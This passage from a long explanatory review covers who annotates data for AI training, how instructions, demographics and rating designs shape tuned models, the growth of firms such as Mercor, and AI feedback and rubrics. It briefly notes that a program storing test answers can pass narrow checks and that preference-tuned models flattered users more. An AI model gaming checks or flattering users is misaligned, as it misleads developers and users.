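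Miceli and colleagues interpret this through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the power to make one's own categories seem natural to other people. Some of this has a simpler explanation, which is that workers had tight deadlines, and several said that clear instructions and fewer categories made the job easier. The interviews establish who decides when a worker and a client disagree, but it is hard to tell from them whether workers accepted the client's view or were indifferent to it. This is especially true in Sofia, where many interviewees had limited English and gave simplified answers.

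Miceli returned to the Buenos Aires firm with Julian Posada for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which also covers three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela. They conducted 55 interviews and read 210 instruction documents. A worker called Gonzalo told them about a hate-speech task whose client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. He said a Latino would read the phrase differently, but the client would mark his work as wrong if he disagreed. On another task, the researchers saw a meme they considered plainly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to label such content racist.

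The platforms' software enforced the client's view. It gave workers the same item twice and treated inconsistent answers as spam, compared their work with answers labelled in advance, and appears to have taken the most common answer as the correct one. Some instructions warned that people who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Workers responded by writing guides for each other in Spanish, partly so that everyone's answers would match the majority's. Agreement produced this way is poor evidence of what people think, because trusting a majority assumes that people judge separately, and these workers had good reason to coordinate.

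Labels still need some uniformity. A trainer told one worker, Cecilia, to "think like a machine", and explained that a self-driving car would learn to treat police cars as ordinary cars if she labelled them that way. But clients also overlook things. The instructions for one road-scene task covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but had no label for people lying on benches until a later update. Workers looking at the images could have pointed out the gap, but platform workers usually had no way to send comments to the client.

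Most of these tasks involved images or social media posts, and OpenAI's labellers had closer contact with the people who wrote their instructions. The field studies are therefore stronger evidence about outsourced labelling than about preference comparisons. Workers who compare chatbot answers through the same kinds of platform may still face similar pressures.

### How examples steer annotators

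Instructions can also influence people in ways their writers never intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 collections of questions used to test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with a handful of examples. For each set of instructions, the researchers identified the most frequently repeated wording in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

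On average, about 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared the same pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers wrote. In a dataset about how long events last, every example in the instructions began with "how long", as did nearly 88% of the questions in the test set. Workers sometimes exaggerated the pattern. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

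To check whether the wording simply suited the task, Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the tasks using instructions without examples, and the pattern became much less common. They also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored about 25% lower on questions with other wording, and the larger ones about 8% lower. A model can thus appear to have learned a task when it has partly learned the habits of whoever wrote the instructions.

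Because these workers were writing questions, and a phrase is easier to copy than a judgement, the finding applies most directly to labellers who write example answers for a chatbot. In preference comparisons, annotators could similarly learn from marked examples like Anthropic's what a good answer usually looks like, but the experiment did not test this.

### Is there a true label?

Gold labels and agreement scores make most sense if each item has one correct answer, which researchers call the "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, argues that developers manufacture this truth through their choice of annotators, categories and voting rules. According to the paper, the field treats annotators as "noisy sensors", faulty instruments that all measure the same quantity, and therefore mistakes differences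 of outlook for errors.

Suppose 3 of the 20 annotators rating the wedding joke are Irish, and they regularly object to jokes about Irish drinking that the other 17 accept. A common statistical method estimates each person's reliability from their agreement with everyone else, so it would rate those three as less reliable and give less weight to their next objection. If the company wants to know whom the joke offends, the method would discount some of its best-informed annotators.

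If the question is about the dose of a medicine, the three dissenters are more likely to be wrong, so it is reasonable to give their answers less weight. The critique is therefore strongest for questions about offence, taste and values, where Zhang and colleagues' findings on chatbot comparisons support it. But a developer who kept every disagreement would also keep errors and careless clicks. Munir and colleagues point to methods that ask annotators for their reasons, which can help to tell a considered view from a hasty one.

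They also argue that workers with insecure jobs give the answer the client wants instead of their honest view, to avoid losing pay. The Venezuelan interviews fit this account. The low agreement in Anthropic's project also fits, because workers there did not risk losing their place by disagreeing, but the harder conversations may explain that figure just as well. A direct test would give the same items to two similar groups and penalise only one of them for departing from the majority.

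Munir and colleagues describe a newer arrangement in which a model proposes the label and a person checks it. People are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, an effect called anchoring. If the model labels the wedding joke harmless and a hurried annotator clicks "confirm", the label may record the model's judgement more than the worker's.

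## Does a model behave differently depending on who its annotators are?

If a company's instructions leave annotators any room for judgement, a different workforce could produce a different chatbot. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the make-up of the group matters because people's social position affects what they notice and which mistakes they catch. They also say that no single annotator needs to be even-handed, since balanced answers can emerge from people with clear and opposing views. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

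To measure how the choice of annotators affects a model, researchers have to show the same answers to different groups, train otherwise identical models on each group's ratings, and compare the models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did all of this in one experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

### Ratings from different groups

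Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid study participants. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Every prompt touched on gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety filtering so that raters would see some offensive material. For example, when a user asked why women are so annoying, the model replied that they are "a blessing and a gift to humanity", caring and nurturing. Readers may find this answer warm, stereotyped or both. Raters also found stereotypes in about a third of the answers they called emotionally aware.

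The researchers estimated 70 differences between groups, and the table lists the seven that were statistically significant. If the groups did not really differ, 70 tests would on average produce fewer than one result as strong as the weakest of the seven.

| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agree, how many of the first do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
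| Men and women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black and White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

An odds ratio of 0.82 means that men's odds of calling an answer toxic were 0.82 times women's. Ali and colleagues describe this as men finding the answers 18% less toxic, which makes the gap of five people in a hundred sound larger. Their summary contains a minor error. It says that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberals did, but in the full results that figure is for sensitivity, and the one for emotional awareness is 27.1%. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

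People in the same group often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both men and women. If gender explained most of the disagreement, women would have agreed with each other much more than that. Knowing a rater's group therefore helps a little to predict the average of many ratings, but very little to predict how that person will rate a particular answer.

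### Models tuned on one group's ratings

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. They trained other copies on ratings of emotional awareness from liberals or conservatives, or from White or Black raters. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored every copy's answers.

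Across the seven models, copies tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a 0-to-1 scale, than copies tuned on men's. GPT-4o-mini also classified each answer as emotionally aware or not. It classified answers as aware about 5 percentage points more often for copies tuned on liberals' ratings than for copies tuned on conservatives', and the gap between copies tuned on White and Black raters' ratings was about the same size. Tuning on one group's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness, nor did tuning on one group's emotional awareness ratings noticeably change toxicity.

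The models differ by 3 to 5 points, somewhat less than the corresponding rating gaps of 5, 6 and 9 points in the table's last column. The contrast looks greater when the rating gaps are given as 18% to 44%, but much of it then comes from the difference in units.

The results for emotional awareness were also unexpected. Conservatives and Black raters had seen more emotional awareness in the answers than liberals and White raters had, yet the models tuned on their ratings showed less of it. One possible reason is that generous raters give a model fewer bad examples to avoid. Another is that GPT-4o-mini may have scored the models by a different standard from the raters'. Two experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 85% of them, but nobody checked whether it agreed equally well with Black and White raters, or with liberals and conservatives. If Black raters' standard differs from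 GPT-4o-mini's, a model that learned their standard would score lower. The experiment shows that feedback from different groups produces slightly different models, but not that one group's feedback is better.

Some evidence suggests that models match certain groups' judgements better than others. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with people who had rated online comments for offensiveness. They built a profile of each model from the cases in which its label matched no human's, ranked the annotators by their similarity to that profile, and examined the closest quarter. When the profiles were based on three other datasets, the closest quarter included about 22% of the men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 29% of the women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When the profiles were based on the comments the annotators had rated, the pattern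 varied by model, and for one model the young African men were closer than average.

Lai and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from pretraining, the initial training to predict the next word. They point out that young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group of annotators, and conclude that recruiting more people from a group will not by itself bring models closer to that group's views. But they did not train the models on these annotators' ratings, so the group's size could not have affected the models. They may still be right about pretraining, since a few thousand ratings are very little data compared with the text a model is pretrained on.

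### Rating scales, voting and algorithms

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and processed the ratings. They used the same toxicity score throughout, so we can compare the effects of these choices with the effect of the raters' gender.

| Change in how the models were trained | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
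| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

(GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. For that comparison, the models learned about toxicity and emotional awareness together.)

Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models, while training on the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, which is the basis for the claim that keeping disagreement worked 53% better. Most of the advantage seems to come from the information that a majority vote discards, rather than from the number of examples. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many examples, but training on the average rating, which also leaves one label per answer, still lowered toxicity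 by 0.229.

Majority voting may also have done badly because there were so few voters. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, so many votes must have ended in ties, which the researchers broke at random. Picking one person's rating at random did almost as well as voting, with a reduction of 0.146. The result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings left the models very little to learn from.

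Every design choice in the table changed toxicity more than the raters' gender did. The gender effect in the table is also larger than it would usually be, because it comes from comparing an all-female group with an all-male one. A change from 40% women to 60% would probably affect toxicity much less. The comparison is limited, however, because the researchers tested only one demographic contrast on toxicity and chose models with few or no safeguards, whose toxicity can fall further than a commercial chatbot's.

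### When every answer reflects the same values

Developers also decide which answers annotators see. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model gives annotators four secular replies, the religious annotators cannot record that preference, however many of them the company hires.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, prepared three of the replies to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. The fourth was the ordinary reply of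 Meta's model, Llama. The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial minority leaned in each direction. Nationality is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models' replies covered. Some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

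Comparisons are usually collected by having a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected sets of four replies this way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that stressed security. Asking the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. They then tried to steer models towards each kind of value with four common methods, including DPO. All four did poorly with ordinary sets of replies, even sets drawn from 21 different models, and much better with the deliberately varied sets from a single model.

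The survey probably overstates how far people want to depart from the usual answers. Three of the four replies were included because they expressed different values, and the main analysis excluded every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary reply. This overstatement would not affect the training result, which concerns whether a model can learn a preference at all.

The researchers also released Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. It uses the varied replies, and for more than 2,500 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the replies, so other researchers can study disagreement directly.

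### Group identity and individual taste

An earlier dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), let people choose what to talk about. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. At the start of each conversation, participants saw replies from up to four models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what made a reply good. They recruited representative samples in Britain and the United States and balanced the other regions. But everyone had to speak English, and the group as a whole was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

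Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with scores spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they brought up, though people of many backgrounds wrote about every topic. The instructions also significantly changed the topics. The researchers asked for some conversations about anything at all, some about the participant's values and some about a controversial subject. If annotators write their own prompts, their identity can affect which situations a model learns about, as well as which answers it learns to prefer. Ali and colleagues prevented the first effect by showing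 everyone prompts from the same collection.

Two years later, 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned to test models trained on the group's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Llama without telling participants which was which. The first was the standard model. The second had DPO training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the same training plus a small set of adjustable numbers for each person, learned from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the user in its instructions, with either basic demographic facts or a longer profile.

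On a 100-point scale, participants rated both tuned models above the standard one, the pooled model by 4.3 points and the individually tuned model by 5.8. About three-quarters of the improvement came from pooled feedback. Some of the improvement came from length, since the tuned models wrote longer replies, which people tended to choose. The tuned models also flattered users more. The experiment doesn't show that the diversity of the feedback caused the improvement, because nobody trained a comparison model on the same number of ratings from similar people.

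Demographic facts helped little. Models given only the user's age, gender, employment and similar details got an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those given the longer profile and 65 for the individually tuned model. The models given only demographic facts also wrote shorter replies, which accounts for part of the gap.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, self-description and stated wishes for AI. After holding its own conversations with the four models, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It reached 40% when it could read the participant's own conversations. Participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be due to GPT-4o itself, but the result fits the low agreement that Ali and colleagues found within groups.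 Someone's background and professed values give only a rough idea of which chatbot they will like.

### Did African annotators give ChatGPT the word "delve"?

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific abstracts. A popular explanation is that ChatGPT learned "delve" from annotators whom AI companies hired in Africa, where the word is supposedly more common in everyday English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, cite a newspaper column by Alex Hern for this idea, with Nigerian English as the example.

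The story is true only if many of the annotators who compared ChatGPT's answers were African, the word is common in their English, and they preferred answers that contained it. OpenAI has published little about who these annotators were. The Kenyan workers who helped train its toxicity filters were doing a different job.

Juzek and Ward looked for 21 overused words, including "delve", in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different parts of the English-speaking world. They found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the story, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which may be too few to show differences in how often people use rare words.

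They also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT. When one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other one about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the overused words made no clear difference. But by 2024 "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and some participants may have recognised it. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include the overused words, which made some of the abstracts worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what annotators preferred before ChatGPT was released.

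Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, offers better evidence that the habit comes from a late stage of training. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, continue the first halves of nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's continuations and 51 times in the later one's. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. The later version had also learned to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers, so the comparison cannot isolate preference training, although the researchers consider it the most plausible cause.

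To test whether people favour the words that Llama used more often after training, the researchers recruited 400 participants through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They chose these regions because AI companies often hire annotators there. Participants read pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content, but one contained more of these words. After excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too fast or completed too few items, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a slight preference that training can greatly amplify.

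That lean is less certain than it first appears. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although only about 200 people made them, using the same 30 pairs of abstracts. A second analysis in the paper allows for this repetition, but its margin of error is about 3 points either way, so it does not rule out an even split. Preferences also varied with the words. Abstracts with more of the favoured words won 54.5% of the time when "nuanced" was not among them, and only 46.6% when it was.

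The experiment cannot settle the story about African annotators for two further reasons. The researchers removed "delve" and 20 other words from the test abstracts to avoid the backlash against those words. They also had no comparison group in, say, Britain or the United States. If British readers had the same preference, region and dialect would not explain it.

Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations for the same result. Most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so annotators may favour them because they tend to be young. People skimming an unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality, wherever they live. There is reasonable evidence that preference training makes models use annotators' favourite words more often, but no good evidence that "delve" is one of those words because of African annotators.

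### Survey recruits and commercial annotators

Most of the raters in these studies were survey recruits, not workers in commercial pipelines. They spent between ten minutes and a little over an hour on the task. Ali and colleagues gave their raters short definitions of each quality, while the PRISM raters received no standard. No client marked the raters' opinions as wrong.

In commercial work, hiring tests, guidelines and gold labels probably reduce differences between groups on whatever the guidelines cover. They leave more room for differences in tone, word choice and other matters that guidelines rarely mention. A commercial workforce may also be less varied than a research sample. If a company hires mostly in one country, different tastes elsewhere will not cancel out even a slight local taste. None of these experiments tested such a workforce.

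On present evidence, a model does behave differently depending on who its annotators are, but only modestly. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, replacing one group of annotators with another changed the models by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method all had larger effects on toxicity. The effect of who is hired also depends on how the task is designed. A company that hires people with a wide range of views will learn little from them if it shows them four answers that reflect the same values, or keeps only the majority's choice.

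## Who does this work now, and how much has AI feedback replaced?

In 2022, about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements used to train InstructGPT. By August 2026 one company, Mercor, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to produce training data for AI developers, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article. Over the same four years, developers also found ways to have models judge answers. Both could happen at once because people increasingly write the tasks and the standards, while models apply those standards to far more answers than people could read.

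### General annotators and professionals

The older workforce consists of low-paid general annotators in many countries, such as the Venezuelans whom Miceli and Posada interviewed. According to *Who's making the most money in AI?*, Scale AI reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion by organising hundreds of thousands of people to label data for self-driving cars, online shops and language models. In early 2024 Scale needed a different kind of worker and asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers.

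At a year old, Mercor was a recruitment agency that used language models to read CVs and interview candidates. The Chinese reporter 周 (2026) recounts in *揭秘Mercor* ("Inside Mercor") that some of the engineers Mercor found complained about pay and how the platform treated them, and that Mercor began supplying workers directly to AI developers. It has since added lawyers, doctors, bankers and scientists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who take such work as office staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and employees who do it on top of a full-time job. Rates can reach $150 an hour.

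One Mercor advertisement sought a bilingual expert in Chinese law with an advanced degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. Applicants had two interviews with an AI and then a paid trial. The job was to translate and rewrite legal material and check its terminology, for at least 20 hours a week over about two months.

Not everyone Mercor hires is a specialist of this sort. Contractors told *Forbes* that the chat group for a 2025 project on Meta's short videos once had more than 5,000 members, though Mercor called the reporting inaccurate. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of "more than five million experts in our network", but in May the company had put its active contractors at a little over 30,000 a week, about 0.6% of five million.

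### Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI

Most published figures for Mercor come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), mistakes the 70% for growth over the first half of 2025.

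Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its workers, which 茄子 puts at about two-thirds of the total, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. In November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that clients were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $2 billion in June.

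Surge AI is less well known than Mercor but probably had higher revenue in 2025. It hires workers through DataAnnotation, a platform it owns. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, put Surge's annual revenue above $1 billion, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025. The encyclopaedia entry *Surge AI* lists 110 employees, evidently not counting the annotators.

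Scale AI has changed the most. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion and hired its founder, and by September Scale was moving beyond data labelling into AI applications and services (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). Its revenue still reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2025, its best so far (Heath, *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, 2026). In early December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading AI developers, though a spokesman said Scale was still investing in that business (Faisal, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, 2026).

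### Judgement under written principles

In RLHF, people label an initial batch of comparisons, and a reward model then scores most of the outputs. AI feedback also reduces the number of comparisons people label.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the best-known version of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm and used it in two stages. In the first, a model answered a provocative prompt, used one of the principles to criticise its answer, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, much as they would have with human choices.

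People still did much of the work. The model made about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, but crowdworkers made about 135,000 for helpfulness. People had also written more than 42,000 of the provocative prompts. The researchers chose the principles themselves, although companies have since experimented with asking the public.

AI feedback replaced the human comparisons about harm, which had required workers to coax a model into producing harmful text and then read it. It also makes revisions easier. If a company changes its view of what is harmful, it can edit a sentence and rerun the comparisons, whereas human annotators would have to start again. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm. The judging model relies on what it learned from its training text and from earlier human feedback, so some past annotators' judgements still influence its choices,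 though nobody consults those annotators again.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without having people or another AI judge its answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against a set of tests, and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Human work moves to an earlier stage, when people have to write the problem, find the right answer and decide what the tests will cover. If the tests check a function on only three inputs, a program that only stores those three results will pass.

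This preparation can be laborious. For APEX-SWE, a set of software tasks that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, engineers adapted real faults and repairs from projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. 周 describes how an engineer made one fault-finding task. The engineer wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs, hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and set up chat records, monitoring tools, a working copy of the software and a reference repair. An AI agent then had to find and fix the fault, and tests or written criteria determined whether it had succeeded.

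Other companies build simulated workplaces. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some settings, while Mercor maintains that fields such as law will still need experts. Simulated workplaces remove the need for a person to watch each attempt, but somebody must still know what an accountant does with the software and what a finished set of accounts looks like.

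### Rubrics that a model applies

A program cannot easily test a legal memo, which may cite the right statute and still miss the main risk to the client. Rubrics extend automatic scoring to this kind of work because a model can check the criteria one at a time.

The client often chooses the subject of the tasks. For example, a developer whose model keeps making mistakes with a certain type of contract can order tasks on that type. On some Mercor projects, a "writer" then drafts a prompt, a rubric and any accompanying files, and a "reviewer" approves the task, sends it back or gives comments. Some tasks are discarded.

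Mercor told *Time* that AI graders agreed with human ones 89% of the time on APEX, its series of tests of professional work. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but the comparison favours the AI graders, because "Does the memo cite the statute?" is an easier question than "Which memo is better?" Some agreement also happens by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for. Suppose the 89% refers to single yes-or-no criteria. If answers meet half of them, kappa is 0.78. If answers meet 80% of them, two graders who guessed at that rate would agree 68% of the time, and kappa falls to about 0.66. On a rubric with 20 criteria, the model and a person would disagree about two on average.

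| Method | What people still supply | How far one piece of input reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | A choice between two answers | One pair directly, and similar answers through the reward model |
| AI feedback under principles | The principles, many of the prompts, earlier human feedback | Potentially every comparison the model makes |
| Checkable reward | Problems, correct answers, tests | Every attempt at that problem |
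| Rubric applied by a model | Tasks, criteria, review, spot checks of the grader | Every answer to that task |

### How much one person's judgement counts

Suppose a lawyer spends an afternoon writing a task about a business dispute, with a rubric of 20 one-point criteria. If the task is used 50 times in training and the model makes 64 attempts each time, the grader applies the rubric to 3,200 answers and makes 64,000 checks. In the same afternoon, the lawyer might have judged a few dozen pairs of answers in preference comparisons.

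The comparisons would have had some influence beyond those pairs, through the reward model. But a reward model learns from thousands of choices by many people, so one person's odd preference usually has little effect. Other people's choices don't dilute a criterion. If the lawyer believes that good advice recommends mediation before a lawsuit and makes that a criterion, every answer that omits this recommendation loses a point.

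One point in 20 sounds minor, but some training methods magnify it. GRPO, for example, usually compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and ones with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if four answers meet all the other criteria but only two recommend mediation, they score 20, 20, 19 and 19. The average is 19.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if mediation were the only criterion and the scores were 1, 1, 0 and 0. As a model gets better at meeting the uncontroversial criteria, the contested ones can therefore come to determine which answers training rewards.

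A rubric also leaves less trace of disagreement. If ten annotators split six to four over mediation, their answers record the split, even if the developer later ignores it. A rubric records what its writer and reviewer settled on, and the finished scores don't show that another lawyer might have left the criterion out.

The number of people who shape AI models has not fallen overall. Mercor alone has hundreds of times as many active contractors as InstructGPT had labellers. But fewer people now set any particular standard, often just a writer and a reviewer. Written principles concentrate influence much further, because the few people who write them can affect a model's answers on every subject.

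### Is demand for human work falling?

Spending on this work is rising. 周 reports that Mercor was paying contractors more than $14 million a week in May 2026. The August figure of more than $4 million a day comes to about $28 million a week, if Mercor pays that much every day. Both reports give a figure of about 30,000 contractors, so pay or hours per contractor may have grown more than the workforce, but the numbers are too rough to be sure.

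Mercor's growth does not appear to have come only from taking rivals' customers, since Surge and Scale both reported record or near-record sums for 2025. Investors expect further growth. Snorkel AI, another supplier, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026), and a Chinese company with only $30 million in orders was valued at $1 billion (The Information, *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). These valuations reflect investors' hopes, which may be quite different from what AI developers will buy.

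There is better evidence that demand has moved from simple tasks to specialised ones. This evidence includes Scale's 2024 request for engineers, the makeup of Mercor's workforce and Mercor's purchase of Deeptune. Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk is also consistent with the shift, but rivals had already taken many of its workers, so the closure doesn't show how much AI feedback contributed. Company revenues provide almost no information about ordinary preference comparisons, the central task of RLHF in 2022, because they are not broken down by type of task.

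Mercor's forecast implies that people will do more work in total for a smaller share of the money. Mercor has told potential investors to expect revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 56%, up from 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Direct costs, including contractors' pay, would fall from 67% of revenue to 44%, but that would still be about $30 billion, far more than contractors earn now. The forecast is a sales pitch, and it depends on ordinary companies replacing AI developers as Mercor's main customers. AI developers now provide 91% of its revenue, so the forecast could fail if two or three of them decided to do the work themselves.

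### Simulated participants

Some researchers want to replace human participants with models that answer as a participant would. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, from 13 papers and three commercial products. Four concerned AI development, including Anthropic's work on AI feedback, and the rest covered fields such as psychology, surveys and product design. Ten broadly favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical.

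Fourteen of the proposals mentioned speed or scale, and eight mentioned cost. One estimated that a model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on Mechanical Turk. Eight suggested that models could add demographic diversity, for instance by answering as women or members of racial minorities. Six aimed to protect people from harm, such as the distress of reading abusive text.

Agnew and colleagues raise several practical problems. Models produce fabricated information, imitate some groups much better than others, and reflect public opinion only as of their training. A model trained before 2018, for example, would have missed the change in social media users' worries about privacy that spring. The paper acknowledges that better models may solve these problems. In the PRISM follow-up, however, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance at picking participants' favourite chatbots.

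The paper's main objection would apply even if the imitation were perfect. It argues that people take part in a project not only to supply data, but also to make developers respond to their interests and to have some power over what happens. A real participant can withhold data, complain, walk out or report an abuse to a regulator or a newspaper, while a simulated one does none of this and is controlled by the developer who writes its prompt. Simulating a marginalised group in the name of diversity therefore excludes the people who were meant to be included.

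They add that a developer may not know what a simulated answer means. When a person clicks "2" on a scale to show which of two website designs she likes, a researcher can interpret the click by imagining herself in that person's place. In the paper's hypothetical, an alien moves the mouse to the same number, and the researcher has a data point but no good reason to call it a preference.

The strength of the objection depends on why people were involved. It is weak against a program that checks sums, because nobody asked annotators to check sums in order to include them. It is much stronger when a company wants to know whether Irish people object to a joke and asks a model to simulate twenty of them. Platform annotators fall in between. Many could not send clients comments, so replacing them with a model removes less power than the paper's list of rights suggests, but it does remove their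 ability to refuse or to speak to a journalist.

The case for using AI to protect workers is harder to dismiss. Agnew and colleagues accept that a researcher might tolerate inaccurate simulations to spare people from harm. They write that some participants may be glad to give up the role, but that a really inclusive process would ask them first.

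## What are the pay and working conditions?

Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, but it is hard to tell from that total what a typical annotator earns. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers with 15 longer interviews, found a median wage of $15 an hour. It was published by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and work.

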